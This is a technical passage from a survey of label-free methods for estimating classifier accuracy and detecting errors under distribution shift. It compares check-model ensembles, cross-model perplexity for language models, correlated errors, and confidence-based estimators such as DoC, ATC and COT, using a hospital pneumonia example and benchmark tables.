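- **A.** Where the classifier is right, the ensemble's members are rarely wrong. Let ν be the probability that a random member is wrong on such an input.
- **B.** On inputs flagged in the previous round, the new members mostly disagree with the classifier. Let γ be the probability that they agree.
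- **C.** On errors not yet flagged, the members are either reliably right or often disagree with each other. Let σ² be the probability that two random members disagree on the errors where they aren't reliably right.

Under Condition C, an ensemble can detect an error without the correct label. If two random members disagree on an input with probability d, no class can receive more than √(1 − d) of the votes. When d = 0.5, the classifier's answer has at most 71% of the votes, so a threshold of τ = 0.75 flags it even if every member is wrong.

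With e for the classifier's error rate, and one convenient choice of the theorem's remaining constant, the guarantee after enough rounds is:

false alarms ≤ ν/(1 − τ) of the right predictions

missed errors ≤ ε of the wrong predictions, where ε = (4γ/τσ²) · [1 + (ν/(1 − τ)) · (1 − e)/e].

The share of wrong verdicts is at most the sum of these limits, and the estimation error is at most the larger one. For the digits with coloured backgrounds, Chen and colleagues measured ν = 3.15%, γ = 0.57% and σ² = 26.5%. With these values, the theorem requires a threshold of about 0.9 and guarantees an accuracy estimate within about 8 points of the true accuracy and wrong verdicts on at most 16% of the inputs, after up to about 160 rounds. But the actual estimate was off by only 0.3 points after three rounds.

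The practical algorithm replaces the threshold with a vote, which is more lenient than any threshold the theorem allows. More importantly, the hospital can measure γ without labels but not ν or σ², because both depend on which predictions are right. The theorem states no assumption about the shift, but its conditions must imply one, since no method works for every shift.

### Results on 59 pairs of datasets

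Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 12 pairs of digit datasets, 6 pairs of office-object datasets, 19 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10, 10 sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) and 12 pairs of Amazon review datasets. The table gives the mean estimation error in points, followed by the mean F1 for flagging wrong predictions, all for ordinary networks. The confidence column uses average confidence to make the estimate and a threshold chosen on source data to flag errors.

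| Datasets | Confidence | Proxy risk | RI | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 / 0.467 | 8.5 / 0.844 | 16.4 / 0.698 | 2.3 / 0.881 |
| Office objects | 5.4 / 0.281 | 3.3 / 0.605 | 5.1 / 0.715 | 2.9 / 0.767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.3 / 0.505 | 5.3 / 0.850 | 14.9 / 0.654 | 2.2 / 0.872 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 / 0.692 | 11.9 / 0.755 | 1.5 / 0.792 | 3.5 / 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 / 0.420 | 2.1 / 0.417 | 6.5 / 0.384 | 1.8 / 0.426 |

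RM had the highest F1 on all five collections and the smallest estimation error on four. On digits, it also came first for each of six network designs, with estimation errors between 2.0 and 4.7 points.

Some of these successes occur because the check models are better classifiers than the model they check. On the digits with coloured backgrounds, RM's ensemble was right on 94.0% of the images and the original classifier on 27.2%. In such a case, replacing the classifier would be better than checking it. But on one iWildCam set, the ensemble was right on only 39.7% of the images and the classifier on 46.4%, and the accuracy estimate was still within about 2 points of the true value.

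The iWildCam F1 scores look better than they are because the classifier is wrong so often. On a set where its accuracy was 34.0%, RM's flags had an F1 of 0.787, but flagging every image would have given 0.795. RM also scored 0.787 on the set with 46.4% accuracy, where flagging every image would have given 0.698.

### A better estimate without better flags

On iWildCam, RI's accuracy estimates were more than twice as close to the true accuracy as RM's, but RM had a marginally higher F1 for detecting individual errors. Species frequencies differ between the source and target photographs, which makes it harder for RM to match features correctly. RI avoids that problem, but this improves only its estimate of overall accuracy.

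The Amazon reviews show more clearly that a method can estimate accuracy well and still flag errors poorly. RI's accuracy estimates were off by 6.5 points, compared with 29.0 for average confidence, but its flags had the lowest F1 of the four methods. Proxy risk estimated accuracy to within 2.1 points, but its flags were no better than those from a confidence threshold. RM's estimates were the closest, although more than half of its flags were probably false alarms, as noted earlier. RM also probably missed more than half of the classifier's errors. Because these reviews have only two categories, its ensemble must have made the same wrong prediction as the classifier on every error it missed.

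A user who needs to know which predictions are wrong can't choose a method by its estimation error, because in two other comparisons the method with the smaller estimation error had the worse F1. On office objects, proxy risk had the smaller estimation error (3.3 points against 5.1 for RI), but RI had the better F1 (0.715 against 0.605). On the Amazon reviews, when the classifier had the same architecture as the check models, RM had the smaller estimation error (2.2 points against 6.2 for RI), but RI had the better F1 (0.453 against 0.440).

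### Language models as check models

Newer work applies the idea to language models, often without training a check model at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second language model read the first one's answer and measure how unlikely it finds each token, or piece of text. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is

exp( −(1/L) · Σ log p(token) ),

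where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the second model's probability for each one. If that probability is 0.5 for every token, the score is 2, and if it is 0.01, the score is 100. A high score suggests an error.

On MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. The advantage was largest for confident errors. With OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B checking, the score's AUROC was 0.896, while that of OLMo's entropy was 0.503, about the same as guessing.

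The next table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more than five points more accurate than the first:

| Sign of an error | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia alone | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model finds the answer unlikely | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model, when asked, doubts the answer | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
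| Second model gives a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| First model's ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

The original check-model rule, which compares the two models' answers, was the best of the four on three of the benchmarks. But these conditions favour it, because the second model was always clearly better. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions that came with a source text, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

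### Shared mistakes

Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that every member makes. If every network relies on the hospital's metal token, for example, they may all misread the same healthy patient's X-ray as pneumonia. Condition C then fails, and further rounds may not help, because self-training can only start from errors that some check model has already revealed.

Disagreement also misses errors when all the members are unsure in the same way. If every member gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, they don't disagree, although a calibrated ensemble would be wrong on 45% of such films. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members that classify by their average prediction. When 10% of inputs were chosen for human review, choosing by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than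 choosing by the entropy of the average prediction, which includes both disagreement and shared doubt. Even in the setting most favourable to disagreement, the gap grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50. The simulations used no trained networks, and they tested how well disagreement finds an ensemble's own errors, not those of a separate classifier.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers.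 The grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They were too low for more accurate models, because their right answers often differed from the grader's.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

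Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much a second model can miss. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they do so 9.8% of the time, so disagreement exposes only about half of each model's errors.

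Tests of the formula covered 15 open-weight models and five datasets, using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal state. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore matter more than choosing a less similar one.

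Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models each accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test certified 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The test misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A classifier trained on labelled examples of shared errors ranked new ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar ones.

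### Computing cost

A confidence score requires no extra training, but a self-training ensemble needs new networks. With the usual settings of five members and five rounds, RI trains five networks from scratch and then fine-tunes them for 25 epochs in total. RM trains one domain-adapted network for 50 to 100 epochs and then for 25 more. On the Amazon reviews, where Chen and colleagues used 20 members, the second stage takes 100 epochs. RI can reuse its initial networks for a new batch of target inputs and repeat only the fine-tuning, but RM has to match the features again whenever the target changes.

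With language models, the main computational burden is running the second model on every answer. The second model reads the answer once to compute cross-model perplexity, but must write its own answer for a comparison, which can take up to L times as much computation for an answer of L tokens. In tests by Gorbett and Jana, the extra computation raised the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.756 on exam questions, but from 0.623 to 0.898 on maths problems.

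## Estimating accuracy from confidence over a whole dataset

A hospital that needs only the classifier's overall accuracy can estimate it by summarising the confidence scores it already has, without training any check models. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a small example helps to compare them.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier produces only four different softmax values. The first hospital has 1,000 labelled films and the second has 1,000 unlabelled ones:

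| Softmax value for pneumonia | Prediction | Confidence | Source films | Target films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pneumonia | 0.95 | 320 | 500 |
| 0.60 | pneumonia | 0.60 | 80 | 200 |
| 0.40 | healthy | 0.60 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.05 | healthy | 0.95 | 480 | 200 |

At the first hospital, 400 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier is right on 800 films, an accuracy of 80%. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

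### Average confidence and difference of confidences

Let A_S be the accuracy on the source films, and let C_S and C_T be the average confidence on the source and target films. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on the target:

a = C_T.

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5%. The estimate is exact when mean calibration holds on the target.

Guillory and colleagues observed that average confidence is usually too optimistic, and proposed subtracting the drop in confidence from the source accuracy instead. Their difference of confidences (DoC) gives

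a = A_S − (C_S − C_T) = 0.80 − (0.88 − 0.845) = 76.5%.

DoC is exact when the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets, even if that amount is large.

If temperature scaling first makes average confidence on the source equal to source accuracy, C_S and A_S cancel and the two estimates are the same. In the example, this happens at a temperature of about 1.63, and both methods estimate 77.0%. In practice the estimates can differ, because the usual way of choosing the temperature may leave a gap between C_S and A_S.

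The target may also lack some of the source's categories. ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. Guillory and colleagues then compute confidence on both datasets over only the shared categories. They also fit a regression on labelled datasets with synthetic shifts to estimate how much accuracy changes with each point of DoC. On difficult natural shifts, this cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with the other methods they tested.

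### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts films instead of averaging their scores. It chooses a threshold t on labelled source data so that the share of films below it equals the error rate:

share of source films with s(x) < t = 1 − A_S.

The estimated accuracy is then the share of target films with s(x) ≥ t. The score s can be the confidence or the negative entropy.

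In the example, the source error is 20% and 200 of the 1,000 source films have confidence 0.60, so any threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 works. At the second hospital, 700 films have confidence above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%. ATC responds more strongly than average confidence to changes in the scores. If one film's confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the estimated number of correct predictions falls by 0.35 under average confidence and by 1 under ATC.

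ATC also predicts whether the classifier is right about each film, and on the source data it produces as many missed errors as false alarms. For example, if the classifier misclassifies 120 of the 800 source films above the threshold, it must correctly classify 120 of the 200 below it.

The estimate is exact on the target if that balance carries over. If the second hospital has 170 missed errors and 120 false alarms, the true accuracy is 65% and the estimate is 5 points too high. ATC is wrong about 290 of the 1,000 films, but most of these mistakes cancel in the total.

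The threshold is subject to sampling noise. If there is no shift and the threshold is set using 10,000 labelled examples, Garg and colleagues guarantee that the estimated error is within about 3 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability.

### A shift that preserves the balance, and one that doesn't

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple two-class model in which ATC is consistent, meaning its estimate converges to the true accuracy as the source sample grows. Each input has one reliable feature and one spurious feature that usually agrees with the label. The shift changes only how often the spurious feature agrees with the label.

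In an X-ray version, suppose the reliable feature is a shadow whose strength is uniformly distributed between 1 and 9, with a positive sign for pneumonia patients and a negative sign for healthy ones. The spurious feature is a hospital token that contributes either +3 or −3. The classifier adds the two numbers and predicts pneumonia if the sum is positive. Its confidence increases with the absolute value of the sum.

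When the token points to the correct diagnosis, the evidence for that diagnosis is between 4 and 12, and the classifier is always right. When the token points to the wrong diagnosis, the evidence for the correct one is between −2 and 6. The classifier is wrong whenever this evidence is negative, which happens on 25% of these films.

Suppose the token misleads on 20% of source films, so that the source error is 5%. ATC then flags films whose sum has an absolute value below 1. These are the misleading-token films with evidence between −1 and 1, and they make up 25% of that group, the same share as the errors. The missed errors have evidence between −2 and −1 and the false alarms between 0 and 1, so the two are equal in number.

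If the token is misleading in 80% of target films, both the true error and ATC's estimate rise to 20%. The estimate stays accurate whatever the share of films with a misleading token, because missed errors and false alarms cancel out among those films and neither occurs among the rest. But half of ATC's flags are false alarms and it misses half of the errors, so its F1 for finding errors is only 0.50, even in the model that justifies the method.

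Garg and colleagues prove consistency for any linear classifier that gives the reliable feature a positive weight. In their simulation, average confidence and DoC failed because the classifier was poorly calibrated. If the classifier relies on the spurious feature in the usual direction, the sampling error in the theorem depends on the number of source examples in which that feature is misleading. With 10,000 source examples, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 5 percentage points if the feature is misleading in 20% of them, and about 10 if it is misleading in 5%.

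The result also requires that the reliable feature keep the same range, or support, within each label. Garg and colleagues note that a narrower range on the target leads ATC to overestimate accuracy. In the X-ray version, this depends on how much narrower it is:

| Shadow strength on the target | True error | ATC's estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (as on the source) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 to 5 | 10% | 10% |
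| 1 to 3.5 | 16% | 12% |
| 2 to 9 | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The token is misleading for 20% of films in every row. Removing the strongest shadows does no harm at first, because it increases the shares of missed errors and false alarms equally. Once the maximum strength drops below 4, removing them also removes films that would have been false alarms, leaving more missed errors than false alarms. Removing the faintest shadows has the opposite effect, because it removes missed errors.

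### Confidence optimal transport

None of the three methods accounts for how often the classifier predicts each category. In the first example, the classifier labels 70% of the second hospital's films as pneumonia. If the true prevalence there is 40%, as at the first hospital, at least 30% of the predictions must be wrong, whatever the confidence scores. Lu, Qin and colleagues call the gap between the predicted and true label frequencies pseudo-label shift in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). On corrupted CIFAR images, they found that average confidence became a less accurate estimate of accuracy as this gap grew.

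Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assumes that the label frequencies are the same on the target as on the source. It gives every target film a label so that these frequencies come out right, and chooses the assignment that best fits the classifier's softmax values. If l(x) is the label assigned to film x and p_l(x) is the softmax value for that label, the estimated accuracy is

a = max over permitted assignments of (1/n) · Σ p_l(x).

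Lu and colleagues state this as an optimal transport problem of matching softmax outputs to labels at the lowest total cost. The cost of a match is the largest entrywise difference between the softmax vector and the one-hot vector for the assigned label, which always equals one minus the softmax value for that label.

In the example, COT has to assign 400 pneumonia labels and 600 healthy ones, so it must label as healthy 300 of the films that the classifier calls pneumonia. The total falls least if these are the 200 films with a softmax value of 0.60 for pneumonia and 100 of those with 0.95. Relabeling the first group lowers the total from 845 to 805, and relabeling the second lowers it to 715, so the estimated accuracy is 71.5%.

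COT is exact when the average softmax value of the labels it assigns equals the accuracy. If the predicted label frequencies already match the source label frequencies, every input keeps its predicted label, so COT equals average confidence and is exact only if the classifier is calibrated on average. If a two-class classifier is always fully confident, COT is exact when prevalence hasn't changed and all the errors are of the same kind, for example when the classifier calls some healthy patients sick but never calls a sick patient healthy.

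COT's accuracy estimate can never be higher than average confidence, because the predicted label already has the highest softmax value for each film. Each changed label has a softmax value of at most 0.5, so COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, or 15% in the example, even if the classifier is certain of every prediction. In that case, average confidence would estimate an error of zero.

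These advantages depend on stable label frequencies. In the study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH films and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films. Even if a classifier had been right and fully confident on every Mount Sinai film, COT with the NIH label frequencies would have estimated a 33% error.

A second version, COTT, counts high-cost matches instead of averaging the costs. It sets a cost threshold on source data, as ATC does for confidence, and estimates the error as the share of target films whose cost reaches the threshold. In the example, the 300 relabelled films and the 100 "healthy" films with confidence 0.60 reach it, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Exact matching takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so Lu and colleagues split large datasets into batches of 10,000, each taking about ten seconds.

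The unlabelled films don't show which of these estimates to believe. If prevalence is still 40% at the second hospital, the classifier's accuracy could be 65%. If prevalence is 70%, the same films with the same scores are consistent with an accuracy of 85%:

| Method | Estimate | Error if accuracy is 65% | Error if accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 84.5% | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| DoC | 76.5% | +11.5 | −8.5 |
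| ATC | 70.0% | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| COT | 71.5% | +6.5 | −13.5 |
| COTT | 60.0% | −5.0 | −25.0 |

### The 2022 comparison

The best method in practice depends on which shifts occur. Garg and colleagues compared several methods on image and text datasets in 2022. They trained each classifier on source data only and applied temperature scaling before estimating accuracy. The table gives the mean absolute error in points. ATC uses entropy as its score, except on the online comments, where it uses confidence. The disagreement column gives results for the two-network method of Jiang and colleagues.

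| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images, new experiments | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
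| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Four ImageNet subsets, familiar subtypes | 10–16 | 10–16 | 10–17 | 4–10 |
| Four ImageNet subsets, novel subtypes | 22–30 | 21–29 | 21–30 | 7–18 |

ATC's error was the smallest in every row and was usually a few points. Its margin was small on the cell images and Amazon reviews, where average confidence was already fairly accurate. The satellite images, cell images, reviews and comments come from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts.

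Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are more than two categories. It improved ATC's estimates in most cases but not all. For the entropy version, it cut the estimation error from 3.8 to 1.5 points on natural variants of a 200-category version of ImageNet, but raised it from 2.6 to 4.9 points on corrupted images from the full ImageNet.

Every method did badly on novel subtypes, where a network learns a broad category from some of its subtypes and then has to recognise others, such as huskies after seeing only golden retrievers as dogs. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) helps explain the errors. On three of its four datasets, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones, but confidence dropped by only 2 to 16 points across all four. If accuracy falls by 35 points and average confidence by 10, DoC is off by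 25 points. A threshold can make an estimate more sensitive to the fall in confidence, but confidence also became worse at separating right from wrong predictions, with its AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on the same three datasets.

Learning the relation between confidence and accuracy from other shifts didn't solve the problem either. Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for DoC on corrupted and naturally shifted images of familiar subtypes, but the resulting line didn't fit novel subtypes. On a dataset with 17 categories of living things, the regression reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any regression.

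### Later results and the case for average confidence

Lu and colleagues repeated much of this comparison with their own methods, mostly using different networks. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, again after temperature scaling and with entropy as ATC's score:

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
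| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Novel subtypes, 13 categories | 29.6 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| Novel subtypes, 26 non-living categories | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Cell images | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT did best on most of the image collections, including those with novel subtypes. But the corrupted CIFAR sets, like the training data, have the same number of images in each category, so the assumption that label frequencies don't change holds by construction. The WILDS datasets contain label shift, and no method was best on all of them. COTT overestimated the error on the online comments, which Lu and colleagues attribute to changed label frequencies.

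On the cell images and the comments, average confidence was closer to the true accuracy than ATC. This can happen when the classifier stays calibrated on the target data. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.85 on 800 source films and 0.60 on 200, and is calibrated at both levels. Its accuracy is 80%, so ATC sets a threshold between the two levels. If 500 of 1,000 target films have confidence 0.60, the rest have 0.85, and the classifier remains calibrated, its true accuracy is 72.5%. Average confidence is also 72.5%, but ATC estimates 50%. It counts the 500 films below the threshold as errors, although the classifier gets 300 of them right, and it misses only 75 errors among the other 500.

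ATC's sensitivity therefore helps when a shift makes the classifier overconfident, and hurts when the classifier stays calibrated. Corruptions usually cause overconfidence. In a separate test on corrupted images, Kalita and Singh measured a mean error of 4.9 points for ATC and 9.1 for average confidence. When they used their consistency score in ATC instead of confidence, the error rose to 12.4 points.

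A hospital can't tell from a benchmark whether calibration will carry over to its own films. Results for the same dataset can also vary between studies. On the online comments, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 11.0 points for average confidence, while Lu and colleagues measured 1.5, although both fine-tuned the same type of language model. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### A separate threshold for each predicted class

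ATC makes the number of missed errors equal the number of false alarms over the whole source dataset, but not necessarily within each predicted class. In the first example, 100 of the 400 pneumonia predictions on source films are wrong and 80 have low confidence, so missed errors outnumber false alarms by 20. Of the 600 healthy predictions, 100 are wrong and 120 have low confidence, so false alarms outnumber missed errors by 20. These two differences cancel at the first hospital.

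At the second hospital, the classifier makes 700 pneumonia predictions and 300 healthy ones. If the imbalance between missed errors and false alarms stays at the same rate within each predicted class, missed errors will outnumber false alarms by 35 among the pneumonia predictions, and false alarms will outnumber missed errors by 10 among the healthy ones. The change in the mix of predictions alone makes the accuracy estimate 2.5 points too high.

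In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) use a tool called MOVAL, which fits a separate parameter for each predicted class. For ATC, it sets a threshold t_j so that, among source inputs predicted as class j, the share scoring below the threshold equals the error rate in that group. It also fits a separate temperature for each class for average confidence, and a separate correction for each class for DoC.

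A network trained on data in which some classes are rare tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single temperature can correct the network's average confidence but leaves both errors in place.

The classification experiments covered 197 shifts: 95 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and skin-lesion images from seven collections outside the source dataset. The researchers made the CIFAR training sets imbalanced, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in points:

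| Method | One parameter | One per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, after temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC, after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Averaged over the four methods, the error fell from 6.64 to 5.81 points. The change helped ATC much more than average confidence or DoC. When the target contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the change reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large.

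MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy, which is useful because accuracy can hide poor performance on a rare disease. Across the classification tasks, separate parameters reduced the average estimation error from 20.4 to 15.0 points for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and from 21.3 to 14.0 points for F1. These errors are much larger than those for accuracy. Sensitivity depends on how many cases the classifier missed, and a hospital can't estimate that number from the confidence of the positive predictions.

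Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks, including segmentation, where a network marks which pixels belong to an organ or lesion. The method counts each pixel's calibrated probability as a fraction of a true lesion pixel. Suppose a network marks 100 pixels as lesion, each with a calibrated probability of 0.8, and the probabilities of the unmarked pixels add up to 20. The expected overlap is 80 pixels and the expected lesion size is 80 + 20 = 100 pixels, so the estimated F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.80.

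Fitting a separate parameter for each class requires enough labelled source examples of every class. When some classes are rare, MOVAL can let several classes share a parameter. It can also average the estimates from several scores, such as confidence, entropy and energy. Li and colleagues found this average more accurate than an estimate from a single score.

### When a drop in confidence matches a drop in accuracy

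DoC assumes that confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. These models take a table of labelled examples and some new rows as input, and predict labels for the new rows without further training.

The result assumes that a share α of the target rows lies extremely far from the labelled examples, while the rest come from the source distribution. A distant row is about equally unlike every labelled example, so the model attends to them all about equally. In the limit, it gives every distant row the same prediction with the same confidence. The drop in confidence then equals the drop in accuracy, apart from a calibration error on the source data and another, proportional to α, in the constant prediction.

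Suppose a model has an accuracy and average confidence of 90% on the source. At deployment, 40% of the rows are distant, and the model predicts "no" for all of them with confidence 0.6. Average confidence falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%, a drop of 12 points. What happens to accuracy depends on how often "no" is right for the distant rows:

| Share of distant rows where "no" is right | Accuracy on the target | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
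|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | −12 | −12 |
| 30% | 66% | −24 | −12 |
| 95% | 92% | +2 | −12 |

The constant prediction has the right confidence only in the first row, and a hospital would need target labels to check that. Nguyen and colleagues call the limit of extreme distance an idealisation, and typical shifts are much milder. The argument also applies strictly to networks with a single attention layer, whereas real models have several.

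Their definition of the drop also differs slightly from DoC's, because on the source data it uses the average probability that the model gives the true label instead of the average confidence. These two averages can differ even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a two-class model always has confidence 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, the true label gets an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Without any shift, average confidence on the target is still 0.8, so the formula would indicate a 12-point gain in accuracy. DoC avoids this problem by using average confidence on both datasets.

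Experiments on real tabular data and on features extracted from images and text show how often changes in confidence fail to match changes in accuracy. On the seven datasets where the shift substantially lowered accuracy, an alarm based on confidence fired in 74% to 100% of trials with at least one of the two models tested. It also fired in every trial on census data used to predict income, although accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The target group in that dataset was women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so a model that predicted "low income" was right more often. This resembles the last row of the table, where the model becomes less confident but more accurate.

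## Estimating accuracy from agreement rates and dataset statistics

Other aggregate methods estimate accuracy from signals such as how often separately trained networks agree, or how far a dataset's features have shifted from the source data, rather than from one classifier's confidence. Most of them summarise the whole dataset before estimating accuracy, so they don't predict whether the classifier is correct on individual inputs.

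### Two runs of the same training

Suppose we train a network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and each copy has an error rate of ε. The copies' disagreement rate on new data could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε, depending on how many errors they share. Jiang and colleagues found that it is usually close to ε. Their copies of one CIFAR-10 network had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, with an error of 68.1% and a disagreement rate of 59.5%.

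Their explanation concerns all the networks the training procedure could produce. Let q be the share of these networks that classify a given film as pneumonia. The procedure is calibrated if, for each value of q, a fraction q of the films with that share actually show pneumonia.

Take only the films with one value of q. Two random runs disagree if one says pneumonia and the other says healthy, which has probability

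q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Under calibration, a fraction q of these films show pneumonia, and a random run misses each of them with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are healthy, and a random run wrongly flags each of them with probability q. The error rate is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

the same as the disagreement rate. Averaging over all values of q gives the equality for the whole dataset. For example, if 80% of runs call each of 100 films pneumonia, 80 of the films show it. A run misses 16 of those on average and wrongly flags 16 of the 20 healthy ones, for 32 errors, and two runs disagree on 32 films.

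The equality doesn't hold for individual films. In this group, a random run is wrong with probability 20% on a pneumonia film and 80% on a healthy one, but two runs disagree with probability 32% on both. With two categories, exactly one network is wrong whenever the two disagree, and on average it is the first one half the time. So when the equality holds, about half of the films they disagree on are errors of the first network, and these make up about half of its errors. The F1 of 0.50 from the earlier two-network example is therefore typical at any error rate.

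Calibration is sufficient for the disagreement rate to equal the error rate, but not necessary. Suppose 10% of runs predict pneumonia on each film in one half of the dataset and 20% on each film in the other half, so the disagreement rate is 25%. If pneumonia is present in 25% of the first half and none of the second, the error rates are 30% and 20%, which also average 25%.

### A condition that needs the missing labels

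The calibration has to hold on the target. Jiang and colleagues tested this with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives percentages:

| Trained on → used on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons → paintings | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Paintings → sketches | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Sketches → photographs | 52.0 | 29.1 |
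| Photographs → cartoons | 67.2 | 21.0 |
| Photographs → sketches | 71.8 | 25.0 |

A user who measures a disagreement rate of 25% can't know whether the error rate is 26% or 72%. In the bottom rows, the networks often agree on a wrong prediction.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement is never larger than a particular calibration error, which itself depends on the target labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, since anyone with enough target labels to check the calibration could use them to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

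Kirsch and Gal also give a much shorter proof. If p_k(x) is the share of runs that predict category k on input x, the expected disagreement rate is

1 − average of Σ_k p_k(x)².

This is the error rate a random run would have if the shares p_k were the true label probabilities. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, as before. The equality therefore needs only a form of mean calibration, and it can fail for the same reason average confidence does. The proof also applies to a single network if its softmax values replace the shares.

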